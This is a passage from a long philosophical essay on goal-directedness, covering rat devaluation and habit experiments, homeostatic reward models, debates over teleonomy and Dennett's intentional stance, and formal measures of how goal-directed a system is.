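Hunger works in a similar way. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then made them less hungry. In a test where the lever delivered nothing, this had a detectable effect on their pressing only if they had already eaten the pellets when less hungry. A rat's need for food can therefore fall without reducing its desire for food, at least as measured by lever pressing.

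Robert Rescorla got a different result. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, and a single bout of illness paired with one food was enough to reduce the action that had produced it. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close each action was to the food. In their earlier apparatus, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel, and after the illness it pushed the panel less even without tasting the food again. Rescorla's rats had no panel to push, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was their last action before reaching the food.

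Balleine and colleagues taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sucrose. Half received lithium chloride, which causes nausea, straight after the session. The rest received it six hours later, too late to associate the nausea with the sucrose. The next day, the rats treated straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but not the first action. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action without further affecting the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the final action responds to cues closely tied to the food, while the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learnt from experience to give the food. A change in the earlier action is therefore better evidence that the rat is acting for the sake of the outcome.

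### How an action becomes a habit

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for devalued food, but after extensive training they often keep pressing. What began as a way of getting food has become a habit. Not every animal experiment has reproduced this effect, as *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes.

Dickinson argued that habits develop when an animal stops experiencing a correlation between how much it does and how much it gets, rather than after a certain number of presses. A practised rat presses at a steady, high rate, so it seldom finds out what happens when it presses less. Some schedules weaken the correlation from the start. If food becomes available about every 30 seconds and stays available until the next press, a rat that presses once a second collects nearly all of it and would gain almost nothing by pressing twice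 as fast. Schedules like this produce habits even after limited training.

Brain damage can prevent the change. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2002), in *From habits to actions*, trained rats on interval schedules of this kind. Control rats, which had surgery without the damage, pressed at similar rates whether or not the food had become aversive. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, an outer part of a structure deep in the brain, behaved differently. Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005), in *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation*, report that such rats remained sensitive to the food's value in a later experiment by Yin's group.

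Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum has the opposite effect, making rats insensitive to the value of the outcome. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* (2012) describes this pattern as a possible double dissociation. If habits were just a weaker form of goal-directed action, it would be hard to explain why damage to different regions can remove either one. The roles of the two regions may be less separate than this suggests, however. In *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* (2025), inflaming the dorsomedial striatum kept rats' actions goal-directed on a training schedule that normally produces habits.

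A habitual lever press still usually gets the rat its food. Like the jewel beetle on the beer bottle, the overtrained rat responds to features that used to go with success, except that the rat learned its response while the beetle inherited its own.

### Trying to give people habits

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that overtraining has the same effect on people. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

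De Wit and colleagues then failed five times to produce habits by overtraining. In one experiment, students trained for either 6 or 99 trials to press pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and watched whether the students still responded to the warning for that side. Students who had trained longer were no more likely to respond. Two of the other experiments closely copied Tricomi's. In one of these, the one-day group made about 1,900 presses on average and the three-day group about 8,600, but both groups cut their pressing for the unwanted snack by a similar amount.

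Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result also found no effect of training. However, most participants had kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after one day, and the researchers thought the task might have already produced habits by then. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a more mundane explanation. Some people may have still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, in which case their pressing was goal-directed.

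Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money, and then told participants that one of the two would cost them money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly changed what they did. These were 40 of the 52 people trained for three days and 31 of the 55 trained for one day, so longer training seems, if anything, to have made people more responsive. People who adjusted less tended to rate the costly outcome as less unpleasant. The team found the same link when they reanalysed the two earlier data sets, though it was weak. Persisting with an action is therefore evidence of a habit only if the person has really stopped wanting the outcome.

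People may form habits but override them when they have time to think. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants had to switch between two sets of learnt responses. Overtrained participants favoured the more practised set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely disappeared by two and a half to three seconds. Laboratory training may also be too short. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, whereas experiments usually pack the practice into a few sessions. The failures are good evidence against the idea that a few thousand key presses turn a person's action into a habit, but not against human habits in general.

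### From needs to wants

Devaluation shows that an animal's wants affect what it does, but not why it wants food in the first place. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that wants come from bodily needs. The body has set points for variables such as temperature and glucose. An animal's drive, D, is the distance of its present state from those set points, and the reward of an outcome is how much it reduces that distance:

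reward = D(before) − D(after)

If a single variable has a set point of 100 and distance is the absolute gap from 100, the value of a meal that raises the variable by 5 depends on the variable's starting level.

| State before | State after | Gap before | Gap after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| 98 | 103 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 100 | 105 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

With this measure, the meal is worth no more to an animal at 50 than to one at 90. Keramati and Gutkin therefore allow drive to grow faster than the gap. If drive is the square of the gap, moving from 90 to 95 is worth 100 − 25 = 75, while moving from 50 to 55 is worth 2,500 − 2,025 = 475, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

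They also prove that an animal that maximises its total reward will keep its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. For example, if the set point is 100, an animal that goes from 90 to 100 and stays there earns 10 and then 0. Another that sinks from 90 to 60 before reaching 100 earns −30 and then +40. With equal weighting, both totals are 10, although the second animal might have died on the way. If the later reward counts for only nine-tenths as much, the totals become 10 and 6, so an animal that maximises its total will take the safer route.

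The rule can also explain why animals act before they are in need. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature, but when a cue preceded every injection, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learnt to warm themselves in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learnt the same response because it reduced the total deviation from the set point.

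The rule fits well with incentive learning. A pellet may become less rewarding as soon as a rat is less hungry, but the rat finds this out only by eating one in its new state. The rat's need determines how rewarding the pellet is, and experiencing that reward changes how much the rat wants pellets. But the rule does not explain how the rat comes to represent the pellet. In one version of Keramati and Gutkin's model, rewards strengthen whichever responses produce them, which is how habits form. An animal can therefore learn from rewards that depend on its bodily needs without ever representing an outcome.

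It also leaves out wants that meet no obvious need. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, mention play and curiosity, which are hard to describe as keeping the body or the environment under control. They suggest defining a goal as a preference among the kinds of experience that an animal's behaviour is likely to bring. A hungry rat in a maze prefers routes likely to lead to food, and it can treat two routes as equivalent if they are equally likely to do so. When it is thirsty, it needs to sort the same routes differently. On this view, an animal's goals partly determine how it represents the world, so knowing and wanting are less separate than the psychologists' two conditions suggest. The devaluation experiments still suggest some separation, because a rat that stops pressing for spoiled food must still know that the lever brings that food, even though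 it no longer wants it.

### Why might desires have evolved?

An animal could get by with a fixed response to each bodily signal, such as drinking when it is thirsty and near water. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks this works while an animal has few needs and few ways to meet them. As its options multiply, built-in drives become a clumsy way to choose among them, and the animal benefits from preferences that rank possible outcomes. He also argues that other animals make its surroundings harder to interpret, because predators and prey gain by hiding or sending misleading signals. They can easily exploit an animal that always responds to one cue in the same way.

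The philosopher David Papineau emphasises the ability to combine separate pieces of information. A fixed disposition to drink when thirsty reflects the fact that water relieves thirst, but the animal can't use that fact for anything else. If an animal represents what leads to what, it can work out an action that neither it nor its ancestors have tried. The rats in the devaluation experiment do something like this on a small scale when they avoid an action that has never brought them anything unpleasant.

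Suppose an animal knows four ways of getting the same berry, and the berry makes it ill. If the animal represents outcomes, it has to lower only the value it gives the berry, and all four actions become less attractive at once. An animal with a separate habit for each action may have to unlearn all four, eating more bad berries as it does so. But comparing outcomes takes time, as the experiments with fast and slow human responses suggest. A habit is quicker and does no harm while the world stays the same, which may be why animals can act both from habit and by comparing outcomes.

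These arguments explain what representing outcomes is good for, but they don't show when the ability evolved or whether it evolved for those reasons. It may have begun as a side effect of another ability, such as remembering places.

### Does every goal require a representation?

One reason to think that animals act for the sake of outcomes they represent is that they sometimes pursue things that aren't there. When a prospector digs where there is no gold, his digging makes sense only if he represents the gold. A rat that presses a disconnected lever for food is a simpler case of the same kind.

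It seems better to say that *E. coli* has a goal when it swims towards sugar, as does a planarian fragment when it grows into a whole worm, even though neither represents the outcome. Both can reach the same end from different starting points, and both can fail to reach it. A person's digestion and body temperature are also under this kind of control, whatever she is thinking about. On this view, only some systems pursue a goal *because* they represent it. This second kind of goal-directedness explains behaviour that the first can't, such as a rat's refusal to work for spoiled food before the lever has delivered any.

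A thermostat does not act for the sake of a warm room, although it seems to meet the condition about desire. Turning down its dial changes what it does at once, before the room has cooled, as if it had lost its desire for warmth the way the rat lost its desire for pellets. But it has no knowledge that heating warms the room, so if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on whenever the room was cold. Psychologists can test whether animals have this knowledge by changing what an action causes instead of how much the animal values the result. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which responding now prevents the reward, so an animal that knows what its action does should stop.

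## Is teleonomy real purpose or only the appearance of it?

*E. coli* swims towards sugar without representing it, yet finds it too reliably for luck to explain. Biologists often call this teleonomy, meaning end-directedness that comes from natural selection or a built-in program and requires neither foresight nor future causes. Some use the term to mean that the bacterium really has a purpose, though a lesser one than a person's, while others mean that it only appears to have one.

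### One word, four meanings

Pittendrigh proposed the adjective "teleonomic" in 1958 because he thought Aristotle had treated ends as direct causes, as if the need to control buoyancy had caused fish to have swim bladders. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, point out that Aristotle made no such claim. But this mistake doesn't undermine Pittendrigh's proposal, since a biologist can still describe a system as directed at an end without saying that the end causes anything.

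Hennig (2011), in another paper titled *Teleonomy*, argues that this separation of description from explanation makes the word useful. Two biologists can agree that a bird is gathering food while disagreeing about why birds do so. Hennig also notes that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used "teleonomic" in a similar way in 1937, to describe people by what they habitually try to do instead of by hidden traits that supposedly cause their behaviour.

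The evolutionary biologist George Williams (1966), in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, used "teleonomy" to name a field of study whose practitioners would first ask of any trait, "What is its function?" They would call an effect a function only if they could rule out chance. By this rule, they could say that turtles come ashore in order to lay eggs, but they could not say that lemmings plunge into the water in order to kill themselves.

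The molecular biologist Jacques Monod took teleonomy to be a mark of life itself. In a 1970 book he described living things as "objects endowed with a purpose or project", which was to pass on the hereditary information of their species. Yet he also thought science must assume "that there is no intention in the universe" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Jacques Monod*). He reconciled the two views by arguing that accurate copying came first, and that selection among the copies could then produce organisms with a project. This explains how organisms became organised for reproduction, but the male jewel beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle shows that an organism need not be pursuing reproduction itself.

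Mayr complained that Monod's teleonomy was just another name for adaptation. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) applied the word only to a process or behaviour that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". A stag's antlers are therefore teleonomic for Monod but not for Mayr, because they are a structure rather than a process or behaviour.

### What counts as a program?

Mayr used "program" to mean coded or prearranged information that steers a process towards a goal. The program exists before the process starts, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. In a 1961 passage reproduced in the *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), he wrote that an animal acting on its genetic code is neither more nor less purposive than a computer running its program.

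Mayr used programs to distinguish goals from mere end points. He called a process teleomatic if only natural laws direct it, as when hot iron cools to room temperature or a dropped stone falls to the ground. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that a stone must then have a program for falling, since we can predict that it will fall. Mayr answered that if a falling stone killed someone, Engels would have to say it had a program for killing. But she need only say that it had a program for falling. His better answer is that the same laws govern every stone, whereas programs contain instructions and differ from one organism to another.

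The definition is harder to apply to development. Mayr called a program closed if the DNA contains its complete instructions. In many turtles, however, the temperature of the egg determines the embryo's sex. A defender can reply that computer programs take inputs too. But Okasha argues that the program is supposed to start the process, yet which genes are active often depends on conditions around them, so it seems arbitrary to treat the genes as the program and everything else as its input.

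Mayr allowed for some of this by adding somatic programs, which are in the body instead of the DNA. For example, a turkey's nervous system contains a program for its courtship display, and each stage of an embryo is a kind of program for the next. This makes "program" a very broad term. The shape of a riverbed also determines where the water flows and so how the bed will change, but Mayr denied that rivers have goals. He could say that natural selection shaped the embryo and not the river. But then the distinction would depend on selection, and he also claimed that the origin of a program is irrelevant to its definition.

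Reflexes cause the same difficulty. Nagel thought that the knee-jerk reflex was programmed but had no goal. Mayr replied that some reflexes, such as the blink that protects the eye, have goals, while the knee jerk seems to be an irrelevant side effect of how certain nerves work. But inherited wiring produces both reflexes, so blinking must differ from the knee jerk in being useful, not in being programmed.

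For learned behaviour, Mayr introduced open programs, which experience can add to. A gosling inherits a tendency to follow its parent, but soon after hatching it has to learn which animal that is. The idea fits goslings quite well, because experience adds only that one detail to the inherited behaviour. It fits the rat in the devaluation experiment less well, because nothing the rat inherited refers to levers or pellets, and training supplies nearly everything that directs it to this lever for this food. If the result still counts as a program, so does a shopper's plan to buy milk, and "program" means little more than something inside an animal that directs its behaviour. According to Okasha, Mayr put deliberate action in a category of its own. He still called it goal-directed, but could not easily explain what it had in common with the rest.

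Hennig objects on methodological grounds to defining teleonomic behaviour as behaviour that a program directs, because then no discovery could show that it works in some other way. If we found that a behaviour did work differently, we would have to say it had never been teleonomic. The bacterium swims towards sugar whatever biologists conclude about genetic programs, so it seems better to describe what it does first and explain it afterwards.

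### Does biology need the word?

Dresow and Love think that biology can do without the term "teleonomy". They regard it as basically a synonym for goal-directedness, with no agreement about what it covers. The word became popular in the 1960s and 1970s, when many biologists distrusted teleological explanation. Mayr insisted that an evolutionary biologist who asks why a trait exists means "how come?" and not "what for?". But on the selectionist account of functions, "to deter flies" answers both questions about a zebra's stripes. Ayala (1970) argued in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* that biology cannot do without teleological explanations, although natural selection is a mechanistic process. If he was right, biologists don't need a special word to show that they are avoiding such explanations.

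"Teleonomy" might still prevent confusion as a separate word for goal-directed behaviour, since "teleology" can mean either that behaviour or the practice of explaining things by their goals. Dresow and Love answer that the context nearly always makes the meaning clear. "Teleonomy" also can't prevent much confusion while some readers take it to imply a program and others take it to cover every adaptation.

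Peter Corning and others have revived the term "teleonomy" to describe organisms as active in their own evolution. Corning objects to Mayr's distinction between proximate causes, such as the bodily cues that make a swallow migrate, and ultimate causes, such as the advantage that migration gave its ancestors. He thinks the distinction makes purposeful behaviour look like a mere product of natural selection, when it is also one of the causes of selection. Suppose a bird tries several ways of opening an unfamiliar nut until one works, and other birds copy it. If birds with stronger beaks then leave more offspring, the first bird's search for food has changed what selection favours.

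Dresow and Love reply that no Darwinian would deny this, since what animals do obviously affects which of them survive. Mayr only wanted to show that a question such as why swallows migrate has more than one answer. Dresow and Love take more seriously the concern of Kevin Laland and his colleagues that biologists have underestimated how far organisms alter the selection they undergo. For example, a beaver's dam can outlast the beaver, so later generations evolve around a pond their ancestors made.

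How much such effects matter over long periods is an open empirical question, but it is not mainly a question about goals. Earthworms change the soil that their descendants live in by burrowing and feeding, and the effect on selection would be the same whether or not the worms had a goal. The example of the bird and the nut supports Corning better, because the bird kept trying until it got food. Even there, "trial and error" and "copying" describe what happened more exactly than "teleonomy" does.

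### Dennett's three stances

Agreeing on a word would not settle whether the bacterium's goal is real. Dennett approached that question by asking how we predict what things will do. He distinguished three methods, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and facts about what a thing is made of, as when we predict that a dropped phone will fall. From the design stance, we assume a thing will do what it is for, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it was set for without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent and work out what it should do, given what it believes and wants.

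People usually take the intentional stance when they play against a chess computer. They can't calculate what its circuits will do and may know nothing about its program, but they expect it to take an undefended queen. This prediction is quick to make, but it fails if the computer plays badly, just as the prediction about the clock fails if it is broken.

According to Okasha, Dennett holds that we can ask only whether the intentional stance is useful for studying a piece of behaviour. The stance is often useful. For example, if a piping plover imitates a broken wing because it wants to lead an intruder away from its young, it should adjust the imitation to what the intruder does. Okasha describes research by Carolyn Ristau which found that the imitation is highly sensitive to the intruder's position and movement.

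In 1991, however, Dennett argued that the patterns we find by taking a stance are useful and also real, in the sense that they allow a shorter description of what happens. Consider a string of 1,000 digits that alternates between 0 and 1 except in ten places. Writing it out in full takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes about 100 bits, 10 for each exception, plus a few more for the rule. A random string would normally allow no such saving. The alternation is therefore a fact about the string, even though it is imperfect and even if nobody notices it. Some researchers have since developed mathematical versions of the intentional stance.

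Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, including how his fingers would move as he telephoned an order for shares. But they would miss that he could have placed the order with quite different movements and had the same effect on the market. To see what those alternatives have in common, they would need to know what he was trying to do.

On this view, not everything we can describe as an agent has goals. Dennett's example is a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already. The ball in a bowl is similar, since we can use physics to make a short and accurate prediction without mentioning what the ball wants. Dennett saw only differences of degree between the lectern and the stockbroker, and he denied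 that there is a sharp line between real goals and "as if" ones.

### Is a pattern in behaviour enough?

Realists about goals believe that some systems have them whether or not anyone interprets the systems that way. Bacteria, for example, swam towards food long before anyone existed to take a stance towards them. Dennett could agree, because the pattern in their swimming did not depend on an observer. They disagree about whether such a pattern is enough for a system to have a goal, or whether the behaviour must also have a particular kind of cause inside the system.

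Okasha describes a case in which an animal's internal mechanism matters to whether it is planning. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when they have to lose sight of it on the way. They seem to survey the ground and plan a route. Experiments showed that they use a much simpler rule, turning according to whether they can see horizontal lines, and that this leads them along the most direct route. The claim that the spider plans ahead is therefore false, however well it predicts the spider's usual behaviour. Dennett could reply that the planning description should fail when an experimenter changes the lines, and that if it does, the pattern in the spider's behaviour was weaker than it looked.

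A harder case for Dennett would be a machine that behaves like an agent in *every* situation but has the wrong kind of mechanism. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in an enormous table. He concluded that it would not be intelligent, and a realist can likewise say that a machine that looked up its every movement would not be pursuing goals. But nobody could build such a table in full. If one of ten things could happen at each of a hundred steps, the table would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that copes with so many situations must use a more compact method, and Dennett expected that we would often find internal representations in such systems.

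Dennett and the realists differ little in practice about a person, but they differ more about a bacterium, whose behaviour is simple enough to need no representation of a goal. Okasha argues that goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world only if goal-directed processes share some internal mechanism. He thinks the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour, but he doubts that this covers everything biologists have called goal-directed. A tadpole's growth, for example, would count only if something in its genome represented a frog.

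If there is no shared mechanism, Okasha would conclude that people project goal-directedness onto nature. Studies in psychology suggest that from an early age we tend to see purposes where there are none, so these processes may have nothing in common except that they remind us of someone trying to do something. This conclusion seems too strong. Weeds have little in common except that gardeners don't want them, but a dandelion has roots whether or not anyone calls it a weed. Likewise, the bacterium would still compensate for disturbances if biologists had never grouped it with tadpoles and salmon.

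### Do only minds have purposes?

Some philosophers reserve purpose for minds. Andrew Woodfield proposed in 1976 that the core idea of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend it to processes whose inner causes are sufficiently like wants. Nagel objected that nothing in a tadpole's genes resembles a desire, although he was sure that its development was goal-directed. Woodfield's supporters could agree about the genes but deny that the development is goal-directed, and it is hard to see what further fact about tadpoles would settle the dispute.

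John Searle's version of the view is more challenging because it also applies to functions. He argued that biologists discover what hearts cause, but that calling pumping their function depends on valuing survival. If people cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, he wrote, they would say hearts were for thumping, and the noisiest heart would be the best. A selectionist can answer that only pumping explains why animals have hearts, whatever people value. Searle could still ask why this explanation should determine what counts as a good heart.

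The ethologist David McFarland held that not even human behaviour is genuinely goal-directed. As Okasha understands him, McFarland rejected mental representations because he couldn't see how to reconcile them with neuroscience. He would then need another explanation of why a rat stops pressing a lever for spoiled food before the lever has delivered any.

### Four things that "genuine purpose" can mean

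People who argue about whether a purpose is genuine may mean any of four things by "purpose". The first is an objective pattern, in which behaviour tends towards an end despite disturbances and we can predict the behaviour better if we know the end. The second is an intrinsic standard, by which a system can succeed or fail regardless of what a maker or user wants. The third is a represented end, an internal state that stands for the outcome and guides behaviour towards it. The fourth is a conscious aim, which requires awareness of what one is trying to do.

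| | Objective pattern | Intrinsic standard | Represented end | Conscious aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No, its maker or user sets the standard | No | No |
| Heart | No, it seeks nothing | Yes, if selection or self-maintenance can supply one | No | No |
| *E. coli* near sugar | Yes | As for the heart | No | No evidence |
| Regenerating flatworm | Yes | As for the heart | Disputed | No evidence |
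| Rat working for food it wants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Woman buying milk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her newly formed swamp duplicate | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Apparently |

These four do not form a hierarchy. The thermostat has the pattern but no intrinsic standard, while the heart may have the standard without the pattern. If standards require a history, the swamp duplicate would lack an intrinsic standard but might still have a conscious aim, though Millikan would deny that it has the aim either.

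Some of the disagreements are about what words mean. If one biologist says that *E. coli* has a purpose because it keeps heading for sugar, and another says that it has none because it is not aware of anything, they may agree about everything the bacterium does. Ghiselin and the historian James Lennox disagree about whether Darwin was a teleologist largely because Ghiselin associates teleology with ends that act as causes, while Lennox uses the word to mean explaining traits by what they are good for. Whether antlers are teleonomic also depends on how one defines the word.

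Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words. Experiments can help settle whether a flatworm's voltage pattern is a representation or only a setting, just as they helped settle whether the rat expects food. Whether the rat is aware of wanting the food is also a real question, though lever pressing alone can't answer it. No experiment seems able to show whether a weak heart is defective by a standard of its own, because selectionists, defenders of self-maintenance and Searle can all accept the same measurements of how it pumps.

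Biologists who call teleonomy "apparent" purpose are right if they mean that a bacterium may seem to know or want something when it doesn't. But its tendency to reach sugar is real, and so is the history of selection that produced that tendency. It is still unclear whether that history, or the bacterium's own self-maintenance, makes reaching the sugar a success for the bacterium.

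## Can goal-directedness be measured?

The tendency of *E. coli* to reach sugar is a real pattern in its behaviour, so it should be possible to measure its strength. Researchers who try to do this usually build on Dennett's intentional stance, and count a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps predict what it does. Assuming that a mouse wants cheese helps predict its movements if it always walks towards cheese, but not if it wanders at random.

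### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. We can describe it as a device, by giving a rule that leads directly from its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by naming a goal and supposing that the system pursues it fairly competently.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the target". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well just by reacting to the current position. Describing this network as wanting to win is much shorter than describing it mechanically, which would take a very long list of numbers.

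Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn the comparison into a probability. If the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it. As an agent, it takes the quickest route to one of the balloons but makes some mistakes. The odds in the table follow from their figures.

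| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because it led to a hard-to-reach balloon that simple reactions would rarely have led to. The random case shows a weakness of the method. Neither description predicts random movement well, but the method allows only two answers, so it gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device.

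The answer also depends on which goals the observer considers. A guard on patrol walks in circles too, and she would count as a device if the observer did not include patrolling among the possible goals. In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device when the agent description allowed only a single fixed goal, but about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent when it allowed the triangle to switch goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

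An observer with unlimited time could consider every computer program as a possible description of a device, giving more weight to shorter programs. But a program can contain a goal and a method of planning, so a device description can imitate any agent by including the planner, which adds only a fixed length. This would limit how much better an agent description could ever score. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. This creates the opposite risk, that everything will look like an agent, which they propose to offset by penalising complicated goals more heavily.

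### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how goal-directed a system is rather than whether it is an agent.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To test whether the mouse wants cheese, we need a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the mouse supposedly prefers it. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

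We also need to know how a mouse with this preference would behave. It might want the cheese without being very good at getting it, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success, from never getting the cheese to always getting it. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, where a policy is a rule, possibly probabilistic, for choosing actions. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its preference and how well it does. The resulting policies have the form

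P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β is how strongly the preference drives the mouse. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. If β is 0.69, it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which makes this the policy that best predicts the actual mouse.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to what the mouse does, minus the same average for pure chance:

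best goal-based model: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

chance: ln 0.5 = −0.69

goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that never errs is perfectly predictable, so its goal-based model scores ln 1 = 0 and its goal-directedness is 0.69.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best goal-based model | Chance | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
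| 90% | −0.33 | −0.69 | 0.37 |
| 80% | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and that regular avoidance is no more accidental than regular success. They add that anyone who dislikes the result could give a negative score to a mouse that does worse than chance. The unsigned score makes sense as a measure of how much the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the mouse is trying to get the cheese.

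The units of utility don't affect the score. If β were fixed at 1, the model would predict that the mouse goes towards the cheese 88 per cent of the time. Doubling both utilities would raise this to 98 per cent, and a mouse that never errs would seem more goal-directed only because the numbers had changed. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing β afresh each time. They also prove that a system always scores zero for outcomes it can't affect, such as the weather in the mouse's case.

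The maximum score depends on the size of the task. One choice between two options can score at most 0.69, but ten such choices can score up to 6.9, because a longer task can provide more evidence. We therefore can't rank a bacterium against a rat just by comparing their scores.

### Which goal does the score pick out?

When a system's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search for the utility function that best predicts its behaviour. They tried this in a small grid world where a simulated agent had to reach a target without being blown over a cliff. As they widened the target from one square to four, the best policies scored lower on goal-directedness towards it, because it was easier to reach by accident. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone.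 The search had therefore found a narrower goal than the one for which the policies were best.

The measure also has trouble distinguishing ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when a system affects a later outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. If a thermostat affects a cat's comfort only by changing the temperature of the room, for example, it must score at least as high for the temperature as for the cat's comfort. This can be useful, because evidence that an agent is directed at an outcome next week will usually be available by tomorrow. But it also means that a high score for an outcome doesn't show that the system pursues that outcome for its own sake.

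Counting a system's own actions as outcomes would make the measure trivial. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the highest possible score, because we could say its goal was to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up.

### A goal for everything

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers an observer who may attribute any goals and beliefs to a system. The observer knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs, and attributes to it a belief about its surroundings and the goal of making some event happen at least once. The belief can be completely false. The description fits if the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of achieving that goal in the world it supposedly believes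 in.

Every system fits some description of this kind, though the description may be trivial. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), a more technical companion paper, defines a "doom" environment in which success never happens, whatever a system does. Every system there is therefore doing as well as possible, so even a machine that tosses coins can count as pursuing a goal it believes to be hopeless.

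That description fits the machine but doesn't predict what it will do, since any other behaviour would fit too. McGregor and colleagues prove that a description can single out one behaviour only if the behaviour is deterministic, meaning not random. Suppose a machine presses a left or right button at random, and no other behaviour would give it a better chance of success. Its chance of success is an average of its chances after pressing left and after pressing right. Neither can be higher than the average, so they must be equal, and a machine that always pressed left would do just as well.

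On the other hand, we can attribute to any deterministic system the belief that departing even once from its actual behaviour would make success permanently impossible. A lamp that flashes every two seconds would then be doing the only thing that could succeed according to its supposed belief.

New information does not rule out such absurd descriptions. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a description fits a system now, an updated version will fit it after its next action and observation. The update works like ordinary learning from evidence, except that it assumes the goal has not been reached yet. People sometimes reason this way. Someone who can't remember whether she locked her door may assume she didn't and go back, because going back matters only if the door is unlocked.

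McGregor and colleagues describe their result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to anyone who hopes to tell agents from non-agents by observing behaviour. If every behaviour is the best way to pursue some goal, no behaviour can prove that a system is or isn't an agent. Requiring agents to behave deterministically doesn't help either, since that test would count a clock as an agent and exclude a mouse that sometimes errs at random.

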